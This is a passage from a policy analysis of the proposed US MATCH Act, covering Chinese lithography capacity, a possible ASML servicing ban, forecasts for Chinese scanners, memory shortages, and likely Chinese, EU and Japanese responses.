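The best public estimate of that stock, reported by IO+, is more than 300 machines. Import figures make that number plausible. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, puts imports between 2021 and 2024 at about 180 DUV machines, apparently counting only immersion models. Adding earlier and later deliveries could bring the total to around 300. Some of these scanners are in Chinese plants owned by Samsung, SK Hynix and other foreign companies, which the MATCH Act would exempt.

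ASML's head of China gave a much larger figure, telling TMTPost (2023) that the company would have installed nearly 1,400 machines there by the end of that year. His count included measuring equipment and scanners of every generation since 1988.

Three hundred immersion scanners is a large number for making AI chips. Suppose that one scanner completes 4,500 exposures a day and that each wafer of 7-nanometre chips needs 60 exposures. The scanner can then process about 27,000 wafers a year. If each wafer yields enough good chips for 15 Ascend-type processors, one scanner supports about 400,000 processors a year. These are invented round numbers, and a real line would fall short of them, but even if the result were several times lower, a few scanners could print all the Ascend processors that Huawei made in 2025. The American government estimated that output at no more than 200,000, and the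 highest estimate that the House Select Committee cites is 800,000.

The committee also expected American companies to deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025, many of them two to four times as powerful as Huawei's best. On the same assumptions, China would need about 70 to 140 scanners to match that computing power. It has that many, but would have to take them from factories that make memory, phone processors and car chips.

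A ban on new scanners would therefore do little to Chinese AI chip production at first. Low yields and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI processor, have limited production more than the supply of scanners has. In the analysis behind the 800,000 figure, output falls to around 300,000 in 2026 if memory remains the bottleneck. A sales ban would matter more over several years, since fabs could not keep expanding advanced production without cutting other production. A ban on servicing would affect the scanners used to make AI chips today.

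### Running a scanner without ASML

No large group of immersion scanners has ever had to run without ASML, so it is uncertain how long they could. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* estimated that advanced machines might become inoperable the following year if ASML stopped servicing them. AEI's figure of specialised maintenance every six months is consistent with that estimate. But a machine may keep running after a missed service, and fabs that expected a ban would have stored parts.

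Nearly all of ASML's older machines are still in use, but ASML's *Revitalization through refurbishment* attributes this to the company's own refurbishment work. Their long lives therefore don't show how long scanners would last without ASML's help.

Under a servicing ban, most scanners would probably deteriorate before they stopped working. Lasers weaken, sensors drift and the machine aligns each pattern less accurately. A fab that prints a 28-nanometre layer in one exposure can tolerate some of this. One that makes 7-nanometre chips with repeated exposures can tolerate alignment errors of only a few nanometres, so its yield would fall first. This is an advantage for Washington, because the ban would do the most damage to production of the chips it wants to stop China making.

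In an illustrative case, Chinese fabs strip 30 of their 300 scanners for parts, and the other 270 lose a fifth of their output. The fabs are left with the equivalent of 216 scanners. They have lost the equivalent of 84, nearly as many as China bought from ASML in 2024, its record year.

A servicing ban could also leave new machines uninstalled, since the MATCH Act counts installation as servicing. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM International said that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, and the CSIS data paper concluded that many tools were probably still waiting for installation. Fabs have had more than two years to work through that backlog, but any that stockpile scanners before a deadline would also need engineers to install them by then.

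Chinese fabs have some practice in managing without full support. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* reported that Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said the company can service most of its machines in China, but not with American spare parts. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* reported that present rules allow ASML to do basic maintenance on the scanners in advanced fabs but not to upgrade them substantially. Fabs have responded by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the grey market. These engineers can replace modules and recalibrate a machine, but they would find it much harder to make a new lens or rewrite ASML's control software.

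One of the seven repair centres that ASML highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in Beijing, and the House Select Committee cited news reports that the company was upgrading it. If ASML closed the centre to advanced fabs, some of the centre's local staff might go to work for those fabs directly.

The closest thing to a test of full compliance came in October 2022, when American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from the memory maker YMTC. About half of its equipment then came from American suppliers. The CSIS data paper says that American controls reversed Chinese progress in flash memory. YMTC still kept producing, and it is now moving towards fabs built mainly with Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). But it had Japanese and Chinese substitutes for many of its American machines, and ASML could still service its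 scanners. A fab that lost ASML would have no comparable supplier.

### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

Chinese companies have gained ground in most kinds of equipment. CSIS put their share of the home market at 9.6 per cent by value in 2023. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) gives 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2025 and up to 40 per cent in new production lines. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) puts Chinese-made tools at about 35 per cent of those installed at fabs in China in 2025, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier. These estimates count different things and don't form a single series, but in all of them foreign suppliers have most of the market.

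The world market shares in the table below come from *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), an analysis by CSET, except those for inspection, which come from a 2026 market report by the Yole Group, a French research firm.

| Type of tool | Chinese share of world sales, 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% | The strongest category |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | Rising steadily; established suppliers |
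| Deposition | 9.8% | Up 2.4 percentage points in 2025 |
| Inspection and measurement | Limited | Well behind foreign suppliers, especially for advanced chips |
| Lithography, all types | 0.2% | First immersion scanners in factory trials |
| EUV scanners | None | A prototype that produces light but no chips |

Market share is a poor measure of equipment quality. Nikkei Asia learned that SMIC and CXMT kept using Chinese equipment even after it had caused them significant yield losses. Poor inspection tools have wider consequences, because a fab that cannot find its defects also cannot judge how well its other Chinese machines are working.

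The most important news of 2026 came in July, when The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a Chinese state-backed company had started to manufacture immersion lithography scanners. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology. Aishengna delivered its first five machines, designed for 28-nanometre chips, and customers began testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). It reportedly plans to build about 20 more in 2027, less than a quarter of the number that China bought from ASML in 2024.

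SMEE, an older state-backed company, is making progress too. It told an industry audience that over 90 per cent of the key components in its latest scanners for chip factories are Chinese and that the machines are entering volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But SMEE's record is a reason for caution. It built a prototype 90-nanometre scanner in 2011 and never sold it commercially. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that one customer's SMEE machine still did not work properly after a year. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that Chinese lithography announcements often reflect how state money and political signalling work, and that many of the projects lead nowhere. Scanners in customers' factories are better evidence than announcements, but the trials have not yet shown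 what yields they can achieve.

The EUV project is at a much earlier stage. Engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, using some second-hand ASML components. It generates EUV light, but it had not exposed a wafer when Reuters reported on it that December. Tom's Hardware reports that one of the two teams working on a light source has reached a conversion efficiency of 3.42 per cent, while a commercial machine needs roughly 5.5 per cent.

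Forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones.

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips by the mid-2030s | Large-scale production of 5-nanometre chips by the late 2030s |
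| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production of scanners in two to five years | Unlikely within ten years |

The two forecasts could both be right, because they cover different milestones. UBS, a Swiss bank, forecast when China would build immersion scanners in volume. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast when fabs would use Chinese scanners to make 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale, which is much harder.

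The group reached its date by comparing the best Chinese prototype of 2025 with ASML's machines of 2007. From 2007, it took eight years for ASML to ship a scanner capable of making 7-nanometre chips and 11 years for TSMC to make such chips in volume. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. A second method, based on how long the whole industry took to develop the technology, gives 2032 to 2038.

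One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast. ASML had to find out which ideas worked, whereas Chinese engineers already know and have hundreds of its machines to study. They also have former ASML employees, ample state money and AI systems that can write software and run simulations. But ASML had better suppliers and more capable customers. The AI Futures Project lists AI as a large source of uncertainty, and AI systems have improved rapidly since June, which is a reason to expect somewhat earlier dates.

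A Chinese fab with a Chinese-made scanner would still depend on foreign suppliers. Chinese companies provide less than 1 per cent of the light-sensitive resist for immersion lithography, according to Tom's Hardware, and Japanese companies dominate that market.

### The rule that half the equipment must be Chinese

Beijing is already pushing fabs to replace foreign tools. According to CSIS, it introduced a rule in December 2025 that requires fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Press reports describe the rule as a condition for approving new capacity. The government has not published it, and officials reportedly relax it where no adequate Chinese machine exists.

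The rule threatens American and Japanese toolmakers more than ASML. If lithography takes a quarter of a new fab's budget, the fab can buy every scanner from ASML and still meet the target by spending two-thirds of the rest on Chinese machines. Companies such as Lam Research and Tokyo Electron would then compete for the remaining quarter of the budget. They stand to lose much of their Chinese business over the next few years even if Congress drops the MATCH Act.

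### Whether denial buys time or shortens it

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that China will replace foreign machines as soon as it can, whatever Washington does, so selling it more of them only helps it in the meantime. A Chinese government roadmap from 2015, well before the controls, called for Chinese immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030. China missed the first target despite years of access to foreign parts and advice. The House Select Committee argues that further controls would not add much to China's effort to build its own machines, because Chinese toolmakers may already have as much state money as they can use.

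Foreign machines also help Chinese companies learn. An engineer at Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, told Nikkei Asia that fabs share the settings and data from their foreign machines so that Chinese suppliers can adjust their own. Some companies buy foreign tools just to take them apart. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes continued access to Western DUV machines as a bridge to an all-Chinese industry. The CSIS data paper adds that foreign toolmakers used to train Chinese customers and sometimes did research for them. It also cites solar cells, where the United States had no export controls on the equipment and China came to dominate both the cells and the machines that make them.

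Critics of the bill reply that Chinese toolmakers need customers more than they need examples to copy. Scanners improve when fabs run thousands of wafers through them and report what goes wrong, and Chinese fabs have avoided domestic scanners for as long as they could get ASML's. "At this stage, chipmakers have no choice," a Chinese equipment executive told Nikkei Asia about the tools that controls already cover. The combined revenue of China's five largest toolmakers rose 473 per cent from 2019 to 2024. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, predicted in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing technology, Zhang reported. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but controls do push Chinese fabs to use domestic tools, and that use helps toolmakers improve them.

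YMTC fits both accounts. In 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it, the company began replacing its American suppliers, an effort that occupied more than 800 people. Supporters of controls can say that it would have replaced them even without controls. Critics can answer that it was reacting to the American action against ZTE in 2018 and feared being next.

The CSIS data paper tried to separate the two effects by looking at research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers. Spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, and the growth rate slowed somewhat after 2021. That does not fit the simple explanation that the controls caused the boom. But the paper left out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which do not publish their research spending and are doing much of the work on lithography.

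The critics' case is stronger for etching and deposition than for lithography. Chinese suppliers already make usable etching and deposition machines, so each new restriction brings them orders. In lithography, more orders alone would not enable suppliers to build a good machine quickly, because the optics, the light source and the precise moving parts are hard to make. If Washington could get only one thing from its allies, a control on lithography scanners and their servicing would probably gain it more time per lost sale than wider controls on etching tools.

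CSIS's 2026 commentary also argues that countries supplying chipmaking machines have leverage only while Chinese fabs need them, and that each restriction gives China more reason to end that dependence. It recommends exporting more. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee, disagrees. According to IO+, he told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. If he is right, the leverage will disappear anyway, and Washington loses little by using it now.

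Suppose China would have its own good immersion scanners in 2035 without a ban and in 2032 with one. A ban that started in 2027 would keep new foreign scanners out of China for five years, but the allies would lose their leverage three years earlier. Someone who thinks AI will shift the military balance before 2032 should accept that exchange, while someone who expects a long rivalry has reason to refuse it, because the allies may need to make a serious threat during a crisis in the 2030s. Better data on Chinese scanners would narrow this disagreement but not end it.

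### Memory chips during a shortage

The MATCH Act would also restrict CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes flash memory, during a global shortage of memory chips. Memory prices rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 because AI data centres were buying so much, according to CSIS. CSIS expected these data centres to take 70 per cent of the year's supply and said the shortage could last into the 2030s.

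The House Select Committee estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies' share of the world memory market was in the middle to high single digits. If it is 8 per cent and a servicing ban cut their output by a quarter, the world would lose 2 per cent of its supply. In an ordinary year other producers could make that up. During a shortage they are already running at full capacity, so data centres would probably outbid makers of cheap phones and computers for the remaining supply.

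A ban on new machines would work more slowly, by preventing CXMT and YMTC from building the extra capacity that might ease the shortage later. It would affect CXMT more than YMTC. DRAM makers elsewhere are replacing repeated DUV exposures with single EUV ones, but CXMT cannot buy EUV scanners, so it needs additional immersion scanners for each new generation. YMTC increases storage mainly by stacking more layers, which depends on etching and deposition, and Chinese tools for those steps are better than Chinese lithography tools.

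The bill's exemption for foreign-owned plants would limit the damage, since Samsung and SK Hynix make a lot of memory in China. Washington could limit it further by allowing ASML to service CXMT's scanners for ordinary DRAM. But CXMT is also developing the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei needs for its AI processors, and this memory starts from the same kind of wafer as ordinary DRAM and uses many of the same machines. Servicing the scanners would therefore also help relieve the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which has held back Chinese AI chips more than anything else.

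## What China, Europe and Japan could do in return

If Dutch and Japanese toolmakers stopped supplying Chinese fabs, China could retaliate against the companies, their governments or unrelated industries in the same countries. It has done all three in other disputes since 2023. The European Union and Japan depend on the United States for defence, so they have reason to be more cautious than China in responding to US pressure.

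### Rare earths and other minerals

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, lasers and polishing powders. China refines around 90 per cent of the world's supply, and the motors that position the wafer in ASML's scanners use rare-earth magnets. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, Beijing began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and magnets made with them. Officials issued the licences slowly, and by June several European car-parts makers had stopped production lines. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) argues that Beijing made sure the dispute hurt European companies too.

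The rare-earth rule that Beijing announced in October 2025 would have gone further. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and materials if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. A German company might have needed Beijing's permission to sell a magnet to ASML. In November, China suspended the rule for a year but kept the April licences. President Trump tightened export controls on China in 2025 and then loosened them when China retaliated, according to the Centre for European Reform's *US-China tech rivalry*, so Beijing has reason to think that mineral controls work.

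The closest precedent is from July 2023. Three days after the Dutch government published its first controls on immersion scanners, China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optics. It did not name the Netherlands, and the requirement applied to buyers in all countries.

Withholding exports becomes less effective with use, because buyers look for other suppliers. In 2010 China withheld rare earths from Japan for about two months after a collision near disputed islands. Japan financed the Australian mining company Lynas and over the next decade reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent, which still left it dependent on China.

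Slower licensing is probably China's most likely response to the MATCH Act. Officials already see each application, so they can delay those from Dutch or German companies without an announcement and speed them up again if a government gives way.

### China's measures against Japan in 2026

The current dispute between China and Japan began in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. Beijing advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users, and to anyone else in Japan whose use of them would strengthen the country's armed forces. It also threatened to penalise companies in other countries that passed Chinese goods on to those buyers.

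The next day China opened an anti-dumping inquiry into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit silicon films. The measures Japan protested against in September appear to follow from that inquiry. In February Beijing banned dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations, including subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and put 20 more on a watch list.

Beijing took these steps over Taiwan and defence, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to chip controls. They do show that it already has lists and licensing rules for Japanese companies, which it could extend quickly. It also chose targets, defence contractors and a chemical, that did China relatively little harm. Restricting imports of Japanese chipmaking machines would have hurt its own fabs.

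### Punishing companies for obeying American rules

Since 2021, Chinese law has allowed companies to sue anyone who helps carry out foreign sanctions against them. In an article translated by Cowhig (2026), Shi Ruowen and He Qisheng, two legal scholars at Peking University, recommend that Chinese companies hit by American export controls use this right to seek damages or injunctions.

In April 2026 China's State Council, or cabinet, issued two further sets of regulations. One, on the security of industrial and supply chains, took effect immediately and combines export controls, anti-sanctions rules and other existing tools in a single framework, CSIS reports. The other, dated 7 April, entitles China to take countermeasures when foreign governments exercise jurisdiction beyond their borders in ways that break international law and harm Chinese interests, according to People's Daily Online.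 These appear to be the decrees that IO+ reported as carrying heavy penalties.

Suppose ASML had a long-term contract to service SMIC's scanners and stopped servicing them because American law required it to. SMIC could sue in a Chinese court for lost production, and the court could freeze ASML's money or spare parts in China. Chinese officials could separately restrict ASML's business there. If ASML kept servicing the scanners, it would risk American fines and losing its supply of American parts.

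China has punished foreign companies for siding with Washington before. In February 2025 it put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, on its "unreliable entity list" for refusing to buy cotton from Xinjiang, a region whose products American law largely bans. In October 2025 it imposed sanctions on five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, for helping a US government investigation. It suspended those sanctions within a month, as part of the trade agreement with Washington.

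ASML would be a much more awkward target because Chinese fabs need its engineers and parts. Driving the company out would cut the fabs off from both, which is what the MATCH Act's sponsors want. Beijing is therefore more likely to use the regulations to stop ASML from doing more than American law requires. It might tolerate a refusal to service one of SMIC's advanced fabs, for example, but punish ASML if it also stopped serving makers of car chips as a precaution.

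The Dutch government could reduce ASML's legal risk by refusing the export licences itself. ASML would then be obeying its own government about exports from the Netherlands, which is harder to describe as submitting to another country's extraterritorial jurisdiction. Many contracts also excuse a supplier whose government forbids delivery. But the Dutch government would then be responsible for the refusal, and Beijing could retaliate against the Netherlands instead of ASML.

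### Nexperia

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes billions of simple, cheap chips, many of them for cars. A Chinese company, Wingtech, bought it in 2019. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of its products to Dongguan, in southern China, for final assembly. In December 2024 BIS put Wingtech, but not Nexperia, on the Entity List.

In June 2025, according to documents later released by a Dutch court, American officials warned the Dutch foreign ministry that a new rule would soon affect Nexperia as well. They said the company would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to qualify for an exemption. The crisis then developed quickly:

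- **29 September 2025:** BIS issued the affiliates rule, or 50 per cent rule, which covered Nexperia because Wingtech owned it.
- **30 September:** The Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods, for the first time, to take power to block major decisions at Nexperia.
- **1 October:** An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang at the request of other Nexperia executives.
- **4 October:** China banned Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting finished chips.
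- **28 October:** Honda stopped production at its car factory in Celaya, Mexico, because it had run short of chips.
- **Early November:** China began to exempt some civilian shipments after President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November.
- **19 November:** The Dutch minister suspended his order.

The Dutch government said it acted because Nexperia's management threatened to move technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting under American pressure. The timing and the June warning support CSIS's view that American pressure was part of the cause, but the Dutch government could also have had its own worries about Zhang.

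Much of the cost fell on companies that had no part in the dispute. Honda estimated that the chip shortage would reduce its annual operating profit by about ¥150 billion, and German carmakers and their suppliers had to search for replacement parts. The chips often cost only a few cents each, but a carmaker cannot finish a car without them and may need months to approve a substitute. The dispute also hurt Wingtech, because the court's separate measures against Zhang stayed in force after the minister suspended his own order.

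The United States avoided most of the harm. It negotiated the suspension of its own rule with China and obtained Chinese concessions in return, while the Dutch government was left with a damaged company and an angry trading partner. Dutch ministers have good reason to fear that under the MATCH Act they would again take a political risk for a policy that Washington later trades away.

Nexperia is not a close precedent for ASML, however, because the Dutch government took partial control of a Chinese-owned company, which is much more hostile than refusing an export licence. The government had controlled ASML's exports for years without provoking a response as severe.

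### What Brussels has said about the MATCH Act

On 30 November 2026, Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, called for agreed controls and said there was "no leakage" from Europe. He added that the EU shared the goal of keeping dangerous technology from being misused but had "serious concerns" about the bill (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense*).

The EU and the United States also used the word "leakage" in their joint trade statement of August 2025. In a passage about purchases of American AI chips, the EU said it planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones. Šefčovič may have wanted to show that Europe was keeping its side of the deal.

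He threatened no countermeasures in the reported remarks. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, went slightly further, saying that "all European Union instruments remain available" but that Paris would not "react impulsively", Chen reported. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) says that Brussels is already preparing for a possible trade confrontation. Two days later President Macron said Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure. The most relevant instruments for such a confrontation are the blocking statute and the anti-coercion instrument.

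### The blocking statute

The European Union's blocking statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. The list currently covers American measures on Cuba and Iran. Companies must report within 30 days if one of these laws affects their interests. They can sue for damages caused by the application of these laws, and European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on them. Member states set the penalties for breaking the statute, according to EU Monitor.

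To use it here, the European Commission would have to add the MATCH Act, or the regulations that carry it out, to the annex. The Commission can do this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the Commission adopted such an act on 6 June, and it took effect 62 days later, on 7 August. The Commission could therefore act within the defence bill's 150 days, although it would probably have to wait until the bill became law.

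The statute worked poorly in the Iranian case. Lieberknecht's *The renaissance of the Blocking Statute* explains that European companies had to break either American or European law. Most of the large ones complied with American law. The French oil company Total left a big Iranian gas project, and Siemens and Maersk wound down their business in the country. Companies could say they were leaving for commercial reasons, which officials found hard to disprove.

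The European Court of Justice made that excuse somewhat riskier in 2021. Telekom Deutschland had cancelled phone and internet contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank, Bank Melli. The court held that a company need not normally explain why it ends a contract, but if the evidence suggests it was complying with a listed American law, it must prove that it had another reason. The court also told judges to consider whether forcing the company to continue would cause it disproportionate losses, and Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

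ASML could make a similar argument, since losing its American parts could stop it from building scanners. The statute also lets the Commission authorise a company to obey the foreign law if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests. The European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?* describes these permissions as exceptions, but ASML would have a strong case for one. If the Commission granted it, the statute would achieve little beyond a formal protest.

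The statute would also not stop the US from banning exports of light sources from San Diego, because European law does not bind the factory there. The EU would also be requiring a European company to keep serving advanced Chinese fabs, a policy few European governments want to defend. For these reasons, the Commission might threaten to list the MATCH Act but is unlikely to enforce a ban on ASML complying with it.

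### The anti-coercion instrument

The EU created its anti-coercion instrument in 2023, partly in response to China's boycott of Lithuanian goods. It allows the EU to retaliate when another country uses trade or investment to interfere in European policy. Possible countermeasures include higher customs duties, export and import licences, and limits on services, investment or access to public contracts (IEU Monitoring, 2023). The EU had not applied it by April 2024 (WilmerHale, *The EU Anti-Coercion Regulation*, 2024). In January 2026 France wanted to use it when Trump threatened tariffs on European countries over Greenland, but he withdrew the threat before it was used.

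The MATCH Act fits the European Union's legal definition of economic coercion well. Under Article 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), a country engages in economic coercion when it "applies or threatens to apply" a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt a particular act. The American bill threatens controls on Dutch companies unless the Netherlands adopts matching controls.

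But the Commission and member states must also consider whether the other country has a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised, and whether it first made serious attempts in good faith to settle the matter. The regulation's introduction gives international peace and security as an example of such a concern. The United States could argue that it is acting against China's military and that the bill provides for talks with allies. Innovation Origins reported a debate about whether the instrument could apply to earlier American restrictions on ASML.

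The dates in the table assume that Trump signs the bill on 31 December 2026, the Commission starts its examination that day and every step takes its full normal period.

| Step | Normal maximum | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commission examines the American measure | 4 months | 30 April 2027 |
| Member states decide whether it is coercion | 10 weeks | 9 July 2027 |
| Commission talks to Washington and decides whether to respond | 6 months | 9 January 2028 |
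| Countermeasures take effect | 3 months | 9 April 2028 |

The defence bill's deadline for allies would expire on 30 May 2027, before the member states had voted. The EU could move faster. WilmerHale reported that Bernd Lange, who steered the regulation through the European Parliament, estimated the whole process might take about six months. The Commission could also start before the bill becomes law, because the regulation covers credible threats. If the coercion is a threat, European countermeasures can apply from the day the other country carries it out.

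The member states' decision requires a qualified majority of at least 15 governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2026). The Netherlands and the five countries that backed it on 30 November have about 45 per cent of the population and would need at least nine more governments. Adding Italy and Spain would take the group past 65 per cent but leave it seven countries short. A committee of member states would then vote again on the countermeasures, and the Commission could not go ahead if the committee reached no opinion.

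Opposing a bill at a ministers' meeting is much less risky than voting for sanctions on the United States. Governments in eastern Europe that rely on American troops would be especially reluctant to vote for sanctions. The EU is also preparing new trade measures against China, Reiners writes, and may not want disputes with both powers at once. If the instrument is used, the Commission would most likely open an examination, which it can do without a vote, and spend the following months bargaining for lenient American enforcement.

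### Why Japan would probably avoid formal retaliation

Japan has no general blocking statute or anti-coercion law comparable to the EU's, but it once passed a law to block a single American statute. In 2004, after an American court ordered a Japanese maker of printing presses to pay damages under the US Antidumping Act of 1916, the Diet allowed Japanese companies to recover such payments through Japanese courts. The Diet could pass a similar law about chipmaking equipment, but doing so would take time and openly challenge Washington.

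Japan could also complain to the World Trade Organization. It won a case there over how the United States shared out anti-dumping duties, and in 2005 it put a 15 per cent tariff on ball bearings and other American goods in response. A complaint about export controls would be harder to win because trade rules contain an exception for national security. Even if Japan won, the United States could leave the case unresolved by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has had no judges since 2020.

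Japan's strongest economic response would be to restrict its own exports. American fabs need Japanese resist, silicon wafers and coating machines, and METI could slow the licences for those it controls. But this would hurt Japanese companies as well as the United States. Japan depends on the American forces stationed there to deter China, and in 2025 it negotiated hard to lower American tariffs on its cars. While China is restricting trade with Japan over Taiwan, the Japanese government is unlikely to risk American military support or the tariff deal to protect Tokyo Electron. It is much more likely to ask Washington privately for exemptions.

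### The diplomatic cost to the United States

Some of the harms that critics of the MATCH Act describe have already occurred, though not always because of chip controls. Others are predictions, often by people with an interest in the outcome. ASML, which would lose sales, has warned of Chinese retaliation. Its supplier Zeiss, which would also lose sales, has warned of disrupted chip supplies, according to Xinhua. Chinese academics quoted in state media predict that American pressure will erode allies' trust, an outcome Beijing would like.

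| Possible cost | Observed by early December 2026 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Less sharing of information | In October 2025 the heads of two Dutch intelligence services said they had become more selective about what they shared with Washington; they cited political developments, not chip controls | Less help in tracing machines and buyers |
| Less willingness to join later controls | Six EU governments oppose the bill; no public sign that an ally has withdrawn an existing control | Damage to the EU's work on a common approach (CSIS) |
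| Removal of American technology | No public programme at ASML or Tokyo Electron | More designing out over several years |
| Disputes over tariffs and defence | European ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative | Allies may fear tariffs or the loss of weapons and intelligence if they refuse (CSIS) |
| Stronger opposition to the United States | Public criticism by Dutch and French leaders | More support for anti-American and pro-Chinese politicians (Reiners) |

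CSIS and Reiners have less obvious commercial interests than ASML, but their forecasts are judgements about a law that has not taken effect. The loss of shared information could matter most for enforcement. BIS cannot freely inspect Chinese fabs, so it needs Dutch and Japanese officials to tell it which parts their companies have shipped and where engineers have travelled. A government that considered the American rules illegitimate could withhold that information without publicly breaking any agreement.

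Disagreement over chips can also spread to other negotiations. Jetten planned to raise the MATCH Act at the G20 summit in Miami in December, Chen reported, taking up time he might otherwise have spent on other business. In late November his foreign minister signed a joint declaration in Beijing that reaffirmed Dutch-Chinese consultations on export controls. The step was modest and the consultations were not new, but the declaration suggests that American pressure has made the Dutch more careful to keep talking to China.

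Supporters of the bill can reply that allied governments have complained before and still cooperated. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica while lobbying against the MATCH Act, and it has kept every control it adopted since 2023. European governments protested against the 1982 pipeline sanctions but cooperated more closely with Washington on strategic exports a few years later. Allied governments share enough of Washington's concern about China that they are unlikely to abandon their controls in anger.

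This record supports the view that a complete break is unlikely. It is weaker evidence of how the allies would respond to the bill's deadline, because in each of the recent cases they kept the final decision under their own law. In 1982, cooperation improved only after Reagan lifted the sanctions.

Supporters of the MATCH Act can also point out that China retaliates against negotiated controls. In 2023 Beijing threatened "consequences" if the Netherlands blocked exports of chip technology, Quartz reported. *Netherlands Joins the US Anti-China Tech Chorus*, by Echikson and Eitel, says China lodged a sharp diplomatic protest after the Dutch government announced its controls. The gallium and germanium licences followed that summer. If the allies would face retaliation for controls of any kind, fear of it is a weak reason to prefer quiet diplomacy to the Act.

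China's retaliation has varied in severity, however. China did not cut off Dutch industry in 2023, and its protest had little visible effect on ASML, whose Chinese sales more than doubled that year. A servicing ban would hurt China far more than the 2023 controls did, so Beijing would have a stronger motive to respond, whether Washington or The Hague imposed the ban. Quiet licence refusals might still soften the response by letting Chinese leaders avoid a public confrontation, which would be much harder to avoid if Washington published a deadline.
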